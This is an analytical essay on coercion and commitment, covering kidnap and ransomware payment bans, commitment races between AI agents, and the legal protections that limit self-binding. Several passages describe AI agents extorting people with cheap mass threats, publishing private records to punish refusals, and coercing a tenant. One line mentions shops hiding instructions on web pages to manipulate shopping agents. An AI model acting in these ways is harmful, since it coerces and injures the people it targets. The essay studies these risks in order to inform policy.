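Most families will pay whatever they can to get a relative back, and kidnappers know it. Each payment may help one victim, but it makes the next kidnapping more attractive. If families had no way to pay, kidnapping for money would make no sense, so a ban might save future victims while endangering the current one. Unlike a vote buyer, however, a kidnapper can easily tell whether the family has done what he wants. A ban therefore works only if the authorities can find and stop the payment.

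In March 1991, Italy passed Law 82, which automatically froze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives. Until then, magistrates had decided case by case. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study focused on the Calabrian mafia, reports about 46 kidnappings a year across Italy between 1974 and 1984, and about 10 a year between 1985 and 1994. Most of the decline therefore came years before the law, although kidnapping became rare only after 1994.

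Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation for the decline in kidnappings. Some gangs had moved into the drugs trade, which was safer and paid better. Police methods had improved, and convicted kidnappers had lost prison privileges. At Luino, in the north, state forces killed all four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete give particular weight to politics, because television coverage of long kidnappings had made the government look helpless.

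One of those long cases began in January 1988, when kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia. His family paid one billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the law did not yet require it. Casella remained a prisoner until January 1990, so neither paying nor blocking payment freed him quickly.

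The law did not end payments either. Barbieri and Mete think payments very likely continued after 1991, and that covert state money reached some kidnappers through intermediaries, though nobody can document how much. In the late 1990s, kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. They still collected five billion lire, half of what they had asked for, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. A kidnapper who expects families to find a way round the freeze has little reason to stop, and may treat the victim more cruelly to make the family try harder.

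The Irish Times' *The ransom option* describes the Italian state's position since 1991 as sacrificing the individual for the good of society. But it also reports that 93 victims had died in captivity since 1969 and that ransoms had been paid for 47 of them, so payment did not guarantee safety. Other attempts at deterrence had also put victims at risk. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that kidnapping became deadlier when Italy raised the penalty for it, since killing the hostage then added less to the sentence. The death rate fell again after Italy raised the penalty for murder.

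### Bans on paying hackers

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money to restore it or keep it private. North Carolina was the first American state to ban its public bodies from paying. JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard* explains that the ban covers state agencies, cities, counties and schools, and also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. Florida followed in July 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. StateScoop described both laws as untested that year, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation since.

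StateScoop also described a Pennsylvania bill that would have allowed payment if the governor declared a disaster emergency. The exception is humane, but it would give attackers a reason to cause a disaster. Chwang saw the same problem in enforcing promises made under the worst threats.

Britain plans a broader ban. The government began consulting on it in January 2025 and announced on 3 December 2026 that it would forbid ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, but it will be part of the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Other private firms will remain free to pay, though medium-sized and large ones will have to report attacks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools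 and councils*.

The ban would cover only a small share of organisations. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) puts the number covered at roughly 12,500 public bodies and 26,700 infrastructure operators, out of about 2.7 million organisations. Its central estimate is that 22% of victims pay. If gangs chose targets at random, and the covered organisations had been paying as often as everyone else, perfect compliance would lower that rate only to about 21.7%. Gangs' income could fall by more, because some of the covered organisations are very large. But *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), which models attackers' profits, calculates that the payment rate would have to fall to between 2.5% and 4.6% to make ransomware unprofitable.

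The Home Office sees little risk that the ban will push attacks onto other firms, because gangs mostly attack whoever they can get into. For the same reason, Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, doubts that the ban will deter gangs. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), he says it would probably take a full ban to make criminals take notice. If gangs don't choose targets by whether they can pay, the ban won't steer them towards private firms or away from hospitals.

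Some evidence already supports MacColl's view. The British government has long had a policy against paying ransoms, yet in 2023 a gang attacked the British Library and posted about 600 gigabytes of stolen staff data. But attacks on public bodies might have been more common without the policy, and gangs might find a law more convincing than a policy. The Home Office admits that it has no true baseline for payments, so it may never know whether the ban reduced them.

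Gangs can also profit from an attack when the victim doesn't pay, by selling the stolen data or using it for fraud. And when a hospital refuses to pay, its patients may suffer much of the harm. After the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides laboratory tests for the NHS, two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Paying a ransom might not have prevented those delays, but a ban on payments would stop hospitals from trying.

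### What this implies for threats from AI agents

None of these studies measured threats from AI agents, so applying their findings to them is inference. An agent that could easily threaten many people would differ from a landlord or a kidnapper in ways that sometimes help its targets and sometimes harm them.

Hidden compliance weakened threats in Chile but preserved their value in Italy. Chilean landlords could no longer see whether workers had obeyed, so their threats lost much of their value. In Italy, the authorities often could not see whether families had paid, so kidnappers could still profit from threats. The rules on servitude, personal services and discharge largely avoid the Italian problem, because the state doesn't have to detect payments. Someone who uses a threat to demand ten years of a person's wages would normally need a court to make her keep paying, and the court will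 refuse. But an AI agent might manage without a court by repeating its threat every payday and checking each payment, much as a landlord could once check every vote. A human extortionist would find this slow, and each contact would risk exposing him.

An AI agent would probably also be better than today's ransomware gangs at telling who can pay. It could check thousands of targets with little effort and skip those who are no use to it. Partial bans would then better protect the organisations they cover, but they would push more attacks onto everyone else. The bankruptcy discharge should cause less of this displacement within a country, because it is open to most people there. An agent seeking future wages would find few Americans worth threatening. It might turn instead to Americans with savings or houses, or to people in countries where debts are harder to escape.

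Cheap threats are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent threatens 100,000 people at a cost of $1 each, and one in a thousand pays $2,000. It takes in $200,000, half of which is profit. If a legal rule prevents nine in ten of those payments, it takes in only $20,000 and loses $80,000, so whoever runs it should stop. But if each threat costs 10 cents, the agent still makes $10,000 with the rule in force. The rule saves 90 people from paying, but all 100,000 still receive the threat. Similarly, in the ransomware model, if AI cut a gang's costs to a tenth and nothing else changed, the payment rate would have to fall below half a per cent to remove the profit. The Home Office expects AI to increase the threat from ransomware, but doesn't estimate by how much.

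Deterrence mostly helps people who are never threatened. Someone who is threatened anyway and can't pay may suffer the harm, and AI agents could make that more common. A kidnapper who killed a hostage risked a murder charge, and a landlord who evicted a good worker had to replace him. An agent that holds private records could publish them with almost no risk or expense, and its operator might set it to do so every time to make the next threat more credible. Secret ballots protect people from this kind of punishment because the threatener can't tell who defied him. A woman who cannot pledge her wages lacks that protection because the agent knows who she is and that she hasn't paid.

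## Do the protections keep people out of commitment races?

An operator who sets an AI agent to punish every refusal has made a commitment, and so has a target who has resolved never to pay. If neither knew about the other's commitment, the agent carries out the punishment and nobody gains. Ordinary bargaining can fail in the same way when both sides fix a final offer too early. Rules that stop people from binding themselves might prevent some of these failures, but the people they restrict may lose to a bargainer who does commit.

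*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares commitment races to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Likewise, when two parties divide a pie, if one commits first to a large share, the other must accept the remainder or get nothing.

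A race like this pushes people to commit before they have thought. Everyone would choose better with more time, but anyone who waits may find that someone else has already committed. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, with slightly different ideas of a fair share. When they meet years later, each counts the other as a bully, and they go to war. He held these views tentatively and did not claim that such disasters were likely.

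The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could add a clause that withdraws the demand if it conflicts with the other system's, but each might fear that the other would exploit the clause by demanding more.

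### How firmly AI agents could commit

People find it hard to bind themselves completely. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she could not commit to it. He wrote that with an AI system, one could "just alter the code". In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä is more cautious about how well this would work.

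If two AI systems can read each other's code, each can check what the other will do. But developers train today's systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems may be as hard to read as a brain. A system could rebuild itself to be more transparent, but it might first set up something elsewhere that lets it cheat. A company can also commit by delegating to a manager whose job is to keep the firm in a market. The manager will fight a new rival even at a loss, so the rival may stay away. An AI delegate could play the same role, but Leskelä points out that it may be no easier to read than whoever appointed it.

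AI systems have become better at reading code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code before playing. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. By 2025, the best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Reading a short program is still far easier than predicting a large neural network.

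Simple automatic devices are easier to check, but they can go badly wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which would have launched nuclear weapons if the country's leaders had been incapacitated. In 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to overrule it but trusted it. A commitment may be credible only if nobody can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI.

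Leskelä concludes that AI systems may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Checking a complicated commitment takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Crude commitment devices are an exception, because they need little checking and suit destructive threats.

Leskelä mostly sets aside whether AI systems could make credible commitments to people. A person can't inspect an agent's code, so she would have to rely on an auditor or on the firm's track record. That may often be enough. Shoppers already accept that a supermarket cashier can't change the price of milk, and they may come to believe the same about a firm's AI agent.

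### Ten units to divide

A small game shows what a person gains or loses by staying out of a race. She and an AI agent have 10 units to divide, and each decides whether to commit to taking 9 before seeing what the other does. The table gives her share first:

| | AI waits | AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| Person waits | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Person commits | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that both can commit and that each commits with probability *p*. The person gets 9 by committing if the AI waits and nothing if it commits, so committing earns her 9(1 − *p*) on average. Waiting earns her 5(1 − *p*) + *p*. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither choice is better than the other, so

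9(1 − *p*) = 5(1 − *p*) + *p*,

which gives *p* = 0.8. Each side then gets 1.8 on average, and they collide 64% of the time. If only the AI can commit, it does so and takes 9.

| Who can commit | Person gets | AI gets | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Only the AI | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Keeping the person out of the race prevents all the waste, but the AI takes everything saved, plus 0.8 of what she would have had. This result doesn't support the idea that being unable to commit protects her. She would gain far more from a rule that stopped the AI from committing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends working out which kinds of commitment AI agents may make and in which areas, and preserving people's ability to intervene when the stakes are high.

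The person's loss may be smaller than 0.8. The game has another equilibrium in which everyone expects the AI to commit, so she waits and takes 1 even though she could commit too. An AI that can commit within seconds of learning about a deal might usually get this outcome. If so, being able to commit would be worth nothing to her.

### When staying out helps

The average of 1.8 assumes that both parties judge the danger correctly. Suppose a collision costs each of them an extra 3 on top of the lost deal, perhaps in legal fees. Careful parties would then commit only half the time and average 3 each, because the greater danger makes both more cautious. Parties who overlooked the extra cost and still committed 80% of the time would average slightly below zero. When both parties make this mistake, the person would do better to be unable to commit and take her 1 whenever the extra cost is above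 1.25. Kokotajlo's argument that races make people commit before they think suggests that such mistakes would be common.

Collisions can also harm outsiders. If a hospital and a supplier both refuse to concede, patients may go without treatment. This harm gives the two sides no selfish reason to commit less often, so 64% of their negotiations would still end in a collision. If outsiders lose more than 1.25 in each collision, their average loss per negotiation exceeds the 0.8 that the weaker side gains by being able to race. A ban could then be justified to protect outsiders, even though it hurts the person it binds.

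The person herself could be better off if the AI held back from those who cannot race. If it committed against her less than 80% of the time, she would average more than 1.8. A purely selfish agent has no reason to hold back in this game, since committing earns it 9 and waiting earns it 5. But a firm may worry about its reputation, or the agent's developer may have trained it to be fair. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 offered people far more than it had to in theory.

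Training for profit may remove that generosity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might commit not to use powerful AI to trample other countries. It suggests writing such limits into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, but notes that current training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. It also warns that the ability to make these commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States, so being able to commit can weaken the stronger side too.

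### Which commitments the law prevents

In the game, the person cannot commit at all. The legal protections only stop her from pledging her liberty or her lifelong income, so she can still make most threats and final offers, including those backed by a "cross my heart" promise.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example is negotiating for a one-year job worth $50,000 to the firm, and she could earn $40,000 elsewhere. She could deposit $10,000 with a third party and agree to forfeit it if she accepts less than $48,000 from the firm. Like Schelling's house buyer, she would turn down any lower offer. If the firm sees the deposit before fixing its own offer, she will probably get $48,000. But if the firm has already committed to paying $42,000, they won't reach a deal.

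The protections limit how much a person can stake. Someone with no savings can't put ten years of future wages behind a final offer, so the protections keep people without property out of some races over large sums. A homeowner can still take part. Most people, though, stay out of most races because they rarely think of binding themselves and would find it awkward to arrange.

### When the power to commit is a weakness

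The protections matter more when someone uses his own commitment to force a promise out of another person. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments, as in contracts enforced by software. In its simplest example, one player has a coin and the other can trigger a nuclear war. The second player's threat to start the war unless he gets the coin is not credible until he can commit to it. Once he can, he gets the coin, even though the first player has no power to commit.

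Another of their games shows the opposite danger. In an invented story with the same structure, a landlord's AI agent decides whether to renew a woman's lease or sell the building to a rival firm. If the agent renews, she chooses between paying the old rent and a higher one, and she would pay the old one. If the agent sells, the rival would rather evict her than let her stay. The landlord does not want to sell, so without commitments the agent renews and she pays the old rent.

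Nothing changes if only one of the three can commit. But if the woman and the agent both can, the agent can commit to selling unless she first binds herself to the higher rent. She prefers the higher rent to eviction, so she signs. The agent can exploit her only because she can make a binding promise. American law would not protect her here, since tenants can make binding promises about rent, but it would help her if the agent instead demanded a share of her wages for life.

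The rival could rescue her, and would want to if it hated to see the landlord get the extra money. Before the agent made its threat, the rival would have to commit to letting her stay if the agent carried the threat out. She could then refuse the higher rent.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if commitments make no difference to the outcome of such games when several players can make them, in any order, they also make no difference when fewer players can. So giving one more player the power to commit can never make a vulnerable game safe in every order. Letting people bind themselves as firmly as AI agents can would therefore not remove the danger. It would mainly help those who committed early enough, and AI agents will usually be faster.

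How a deal is set up can matter as much as who can commit. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can refuse to send anything unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even after she receives it, and the dispute costs her a deposit. The seller gains nothing from this, so only a seller with at least slight malice would do it. In the other scheme, an outside judge settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who provoked a false dispute could lose money, so the attack no longer works.

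### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written on decision theory, objects that rational agents would not reward a commitment just because it came first. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then average slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5.

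In the ten-unit game, no law stops the person from adopting a policy of accepting the AI's demand for 9 slightly less than five times in nine. The AI would then average just under 5 by committing and exactly 5 by waiting, so it would wait. If it had already committed, her policy would leave her with an average of about 0.56 instead of the 1 she would get by always accepting. She risks 0.44 for the chance of gaining 4, so she gains on average if the policy deters the AI more than one time in ten.

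She will find it hard to convince the AI that she would refuse, because once it has committed, she can have 1 or nothing, and taking the 1 is tempting. But anger may protect people better than calculation here, because an agent that deals with thousands of people can learn how often they refuse insulting offers. If enough of them refuse, even those who would have given in will get better offers.

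Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about sensible agents. His own argument concerned agents who look only at future consequences, and so give in to any credible threat when resisting would leave them worse off. He is less confident that developers will avoid building such agents. He adds that bullying benefits the bully only when enough of the other agents give in. Among agents that resist, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and others may join forces against it. This gives a selfish agent a reason not to commit to harsh demands, but it doesn't help the victim of an agent that committed before learning how many others resist.

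### Making collisions less costly

Another approach accepts that parties will sometimes collide and tries to reduce the damage, but this can leave both sides worse off. If a collision in the ten-unit game left each side with 1 instead of nothing, committing would never be worse than waiting. Both sides would then always commit, and each would end up with 1 instead of an average of 1.8.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It is meant to make conflict less harmful without changing who gets the better deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), for example, programs renegotiate only when their original demands would have been incompatible.

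*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a scheme that works well in the ten-unit game. Before playing, the two sides sign a binding agreement that if both commit, they will make the deal anyway but give all 10 units to an outside investor. A collision still leaves each side with nothing, so neither has a reason to commit more or less often than before. An investor who expects a collision 64% of the time should be willing to pay up to 6.4 for the agreement. If the investor pays the full 6.4 and the two sides split it equally, each side's average rises from 1.8 to 5.

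The scheme does not help a person who cannot commit, because the AI takes 9 units, she takes 1, and there is no waste to prevent. If such agreements became common, she would lose 4 units instead of 0.8 by being kept out of races. The argument that the protections spare people from wasteful collisions would then be much weaker.

These agreements are still far from common, and they depend on strong assumptions. Both sides must be able to make binding joint commitments, and the investor must not influence how they play. If several improvements are possible, the parties may also disagree about which to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that parties who expect a softer conflict may make higher demands, which would give others a reason not to take part.

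*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests one version on language models. In its example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business owner. The owner can tell his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, and if the agent refuses, the owner is unharmed.

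They tried this in 101 threat scenarios with older models, including GPT-4. Simply telling a model to adopt the new goal worked poorly. Having the model translate the threat into an ordinary one, then respond to that in a separate conversation where nothing revealed that the original threat was harmless, worked much better. The other side still has to believe that the agent cares about burned money, and has to threaten to burn money instead of making the harmful threat. Even then, the owner may have to give up as much as before, because the method reduces the harm from threats that fail but leaves successful ones just as profitable.

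## How could a stronger bargainer get round the protections?

A firm that wants more from a person than the courts will enforce can often get it another way. It can sell her many small things instead of one large one, or take her property at the start so that it never has to sue. The rules on servitude, personal services and discharge do little to stop some of these tactics. Other laws cover some of what those rules miss, but lawmakers wrote most of them with human salespeople in mind.

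### Many small deals

Suppose a firm's AI agents sell a woman 100 things a year, and she pays $20 more for each than she would if she bargained as well as they do. She loses $2,000 a year, or $80,000 over 40 years. If complaining takes $50 worth of her time, no single purchase is worth complaining about. Bankruptcy doesn't help her, because she can afford everything she buys. She can stop dealing with the firm, but first she has to notice the pattern.

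Small losses of this kind are already common. The European Commission estimates that manipulative online practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is about €23 a person, which hardly anyone would go to court over.

A pending American lawsuit concerns similar sums. In July 2025, Devin Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he did not realise the subscription would renew, that he could not work out how to cancel it, and that xAI charged him for three more months. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Few lawyers would take a case over $90, so Rose is trying to sue on behalf of all subscribers xAI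 charged in this way.

### Property handed over in advance

The protections work mostly by stopping courts from enforcing a promise, but a firm that already holds the money doesn't need a court. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out automatically when agreed conditions are met. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, describe smart contracts as an extension of escrow that removes the bank or agent.

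Suppose a firm wants to make it costly for a new employee to quit. They set up a program on a blockchain, a shared record that neither can alter. She moves $30,000 of cryptocurrency into the program and cannot take it out. Each month, the firm's attendance system reports to the program whether she still works there. If she leaves within ten years, the program pays the money to the firm; otherwise, it returns the money to her at the end of the ten years.

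An American court might well refuse to enforce that payment as a penalty for quitting. But the money can move without a court's approval. The employee would have to sue to get it back, and if the firm had sent it abroad, she might win and still recover nothing.

A smart contract can pay out only what someone has put into it. It cannot make a person work, and it cannot hold wages she has not yet earned. Her employer could agree to pay her wages into it, but she could change jobs, and a bankruptcy would free her later earnings from the arrangement. Smart contracts therefore threaten people's savings much more than their liberty or lifelong income.

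### A gift that works as a threat

Smart contracts also let an outsider bind himself, which can hurt someone who has promised nothing. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, give an example that fits a supplier and a buyer. The table shows what each gets, with the supplier first:

| | Buyer orders little | Buyer orders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier makes little | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
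| Supplier makes a lot | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

The supplier does better by making a lot whatever the buyer does. The buyer knows this and orders a lot, so each gets 10.

An outsider now makes the supplier an offer that the outsider cannot withdraw. Unless the supplier pays him 3, he will give the supplier 2 whenever the supplier makes little. If the supplier pays, he keeps 7. If he declines, making little earns him 6 or 11 instead of 4 or 9, which is 1 more than making a lot, whatever the buyer does. The buyer then orders little, since that gives her 14 instead of 13, and the supplier ends up with 6. He is therefore better off paying the 3, and the outsider never has to hand over the 2.

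Limits on self-binding don't help the supplier, because he only has to make a payment on the spot. He could defend himself by promising the buyer 2 for ordering a lot if he turns the outsider down. The buyer then gets 15 instead of 14, the supplier gets 9, and the outsider loses 2. The law allows a promise this small, so the protections would not stop him from making it.

Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learned by trial and error. These players turned down the outsider's original offer, leaving him 2 worse off, but the supplier's payoff still fell from 10 to 6. So the scheme can fail against people who don't reason several steps ahead and still hurt them. The evidence so far is theory and simulation, and the scheme works only if everyone knows about the offer and believes it.

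### Other courts and other people's signatures

A stronger bargainer could write a contract that chooses another country's law or sends disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decisions courts normally enforce. Neither makes a void promise binding in the United States. An arbitrator's award of money is a debt, so bankruptcy can usually cancel it, and American courts generally refuse to apply foreign law that conflicts with their basic public policy. The protection is weaker for someone who moves abroad or owns property there.

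Arbitration matters more for everyday losses. Arbitration clauses often forbid class actions, so a customer with $90 at stake has to bring a case alone. In 2026, several American courts considered whether customers had agreed to such clauses. In October, a federal judge refused to send Rose's case to arbitration because xAI's sign-up page did not make its terms conspicuous enough. xAI had already failed, for the same reason, to move another Grok user's lawsuit to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Later that month, an appeals court ruled that two shoppers who clicked "Join Now" had not accepted a rug seller's terms. As National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Arbitration in Rugs.com Case* explains, the page did not tell them that clicking meant agreeing.

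Courts protect people from terms they had no fair chance to notice, but a firm can meet that standard by redesigning its sign-up page, without making the terms any fairer. Firms with clearer pages have won in court. In August, a New York court sent five Yahoo users to arbitration, according to National Law Review's *FROM CLICK TO CONTRACT*. The law firm Proskauer describes an Indiana case in which a court held the victim of a cryptocurrency scam to terms accepted on a Bitcoin machine.

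A firm can also ask a relative to guarantee the borrower's debt, and the borrower's own bankruptcy does not cancel that guarantee. The relative can go bankrupt too, which protects their later wages, but they may lose their savings first. The main defence is the law of undue influence, under which a court can cancel a contract obtained by abusing someone's trust or dependence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), Britain's highest court ruled that a lender must take reasonable steps to see that a guarantor understands the risk whenever the guarantor's relationship with the borrower is not commercial. American rules require many consumer lenders to give guarantors a written warning.

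### Exclusion and loyalty

A promise can be credible without a court if the person making it would lose something by breaking it. Suppose a company runs a delivery and payment service worth $3,000 a year more to a woman than the next best one. If the company bans people for ten years when they break a promise to it, she could lose up to $30,000 by breaking one. The banks in Genicot's model punished defaulters in much the same way, by refusing them future loans.

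The protections hardly limit a seller's freedom to refuse customers who have used them. American bankruptcy law forbids public bodies and employers from penalising people solely for having gone bankrupt, but lenders may turn them away, and a bankruptcy can stay on a credit report for ten years. Competition is a better defence, because a banned customer can go elsewhere. That defence fails if one company dominates the market or if all sellers consult the same blacklist.

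A company may also try to block a customer's AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose software shops on Amazon for its users, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon would probably lose under computer-hacking law. But the court left Amazon free to rely on its terms of service, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). In Britain, a term may be unfair if it creates a significant imbalance against consumers. The law firm Balogun Harold applies that test to bans on shopping agents in *Agentic Commerce* (2026), but knew of no customer who had challenged one.

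A stronger bargainer could persuade people not to use their protections, without imposing any penalty. A debtor may choose to repay a discharged debt, and a worker may choose to stay in a bad job. In experiments, the effects of AI persuasion had mostly faded months later, but an employer's AI agent could repeat the conversation every week. Creditors may not press a debtor to repay a discharged debt, but no similar rule stops an employer from talking a worker out of leaving, though she can still quit as soon as she changes her mind.

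### Rules against unfair bargains

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, which usually means that both its terms and the way it was made were unfair. In February 2026, California's Supreme Court considered an arbitration clause in almost unreadable print. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court says an illegible contract term might not defeat arbitrability* (2026) explains that the clause might still be enforceable. Tiny print makes the way a contract was made unfair, but not its terms. This test is better at catching one outrageous contract than a hundred purchases that are each overpriced by $20, because each of those purchases would probably pass.

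The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that unconscionability may also invalidate clauses in which an AI agent's provider disclaims all responsibility for what the agent buys. No court seems to have struck down an AI-made contract as unconscionable.

The doctrine of undue influence could become more important if people come to trust AI advisers as they trust a doctor or solicitor. A court would then have to decide whether an AI system can hold a position of trust, or only the firm behind it can. The doctrine offers little protection against an agent that is merely a good negotiator.

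Cooling-off rights don't require anyone to prove unfairness. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. The main American federal rule gives three days and covers sales at home and at temporary locations, but not online. Even 14 days may be too short for someone to get over a skilled sales pitch. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) also describes an EU proposal under which people who take out some audio and video subscriptions would lose the right to withdraw, but could cancel during the first month instead.

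Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under the Act's preamble, the harm can build up over time, so a long series of bad deals might qualify. The preamble excludes ordinary, lawful advertising. A regulator would have to show that an agent manipulated people and did not just argue well.

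The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would add a ban on manipulative website and app design that requires no proof of significant harm. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act's more general test of unfairness depends on how a practice affects the average consumer or the average member of a targeted group. This test is poorly suited to an AI agent that tailors its pitch to one person.

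### Contracts that AI agents make

American law already recognises contracts formed by automated systems, so the harder issue is who pays when an AI agent makes a bad one. As of October 2025, American courts had not yet applied agency law (the rules on when one person can bind another) to autonomous AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

Courts have tended to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a Singapore case in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The trading platform cancelled the deals as mistakes, but the courts looked at what the programmer had known and found that the programs had worked as designed. A Canadian tribunal likewise rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about refunds.

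This approach stops firms from disowning their agents, but it may leave a customer responsible for what her own agent does. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* points out that it is unclear whether a shop that tells an agent about cancellation rights has told the customer. If she never sees the checkout page, it is harder to establish what contract she made and on what terms, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

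Under a United Nations model law, Gilbert + Tobin explain, a person would not have to answer for an AI system's action if she could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she would not expect it. This would help a customer whose agent accepts an absurd price, but would do little for one whose agent keeps accepting slightly poor prices.

The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before each purchase, only before some, or never. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent would always have to ask if its provider earned a commission or had another conflict of interest. But these rules would not cover financial services such as loans. The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law and has no specific rule against a shop that manipulates the agent, for instance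 by hiding instructions on a web page.

### When both sides use AI to argue

AI could reduce everyday losses by making it cheaper to complain. Law professor David Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395 soon after she complained about broken laundry machines. ChatGPT helped her write a letter that cited the rent code and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed. If AI cut the cost of a complaint in the earlier example from $50 to $1, every $20 overcharge would be worth disputing.

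Hoffman expects firms to respond by changing their contracts. AI is good at attacking clear exclusions, so firms will make their grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and base them on facts the customer doesn't have. They will also add strict procedural requirements, such as short deadlines and detailed paperwork, so that they can reject claims without considering their merits.

Firms will also answer customers' AI with their own. Hoffman reports that AI already writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff at the insurer Allstate send each day. A well-drafted letter used to show that a customer was serious enough to pay a lawyer. Once anyone can produce one, firms will give more weight to whether the customer files a complaint with a regulator or turns up in court.

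He concludes that outcomes will depend less on the wording of consumer contracts and more on whether the customer follows the procedure, how well the firm can predict who will give up, and whether regulators and small claims courts can handle the extra cases. He fears that firms will pay off some customers who use AI and stonewall the rest, and wants governments to spend more on public bodies that settle disputes.

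Hoffman's forecast rests on a few news stories, and firms that treat customers badly may lose them. But American health insurance fits part of the forecast. He cites 2023 figures showing that fewer than 1% of patients appealed when insurers refused their claims, although most who did won. An insurer that can predict who will appeal can refuse everyone else's claims.

### Catastrophic and everyday losses

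The protections mainly guard against catastrophic loss and leave most everyday losses to other law. Even some catastrophic losses remain possible, since people can still lose a house by pledging it as security. Everyday losses could also add up to more than the losses the protections prevent. If one person in a hundred would otherwise sign away $500,000 of future earnings, the protections save an average of $5,000 a person, while the woman in the first example loses $80,000 through small deals. But the average understates the protections' value, because losing $500,000 at once can ruin someone in a way that losing $2,000 a year usually does not.

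| Route | What the protections do | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Many small deals | Almost nothing until she cannot pay | Consumer law, class actions, cheap AI complaints |
| Property handed over in advance | Shield liberty and later wages, but not the property | A lawsuit to recover it |
| Binding offers that extract a fee | Nothing | A counter-offer |
| Foreign law and arbitration | Still apply in American courts | Rules on clear notice, unconscionability |
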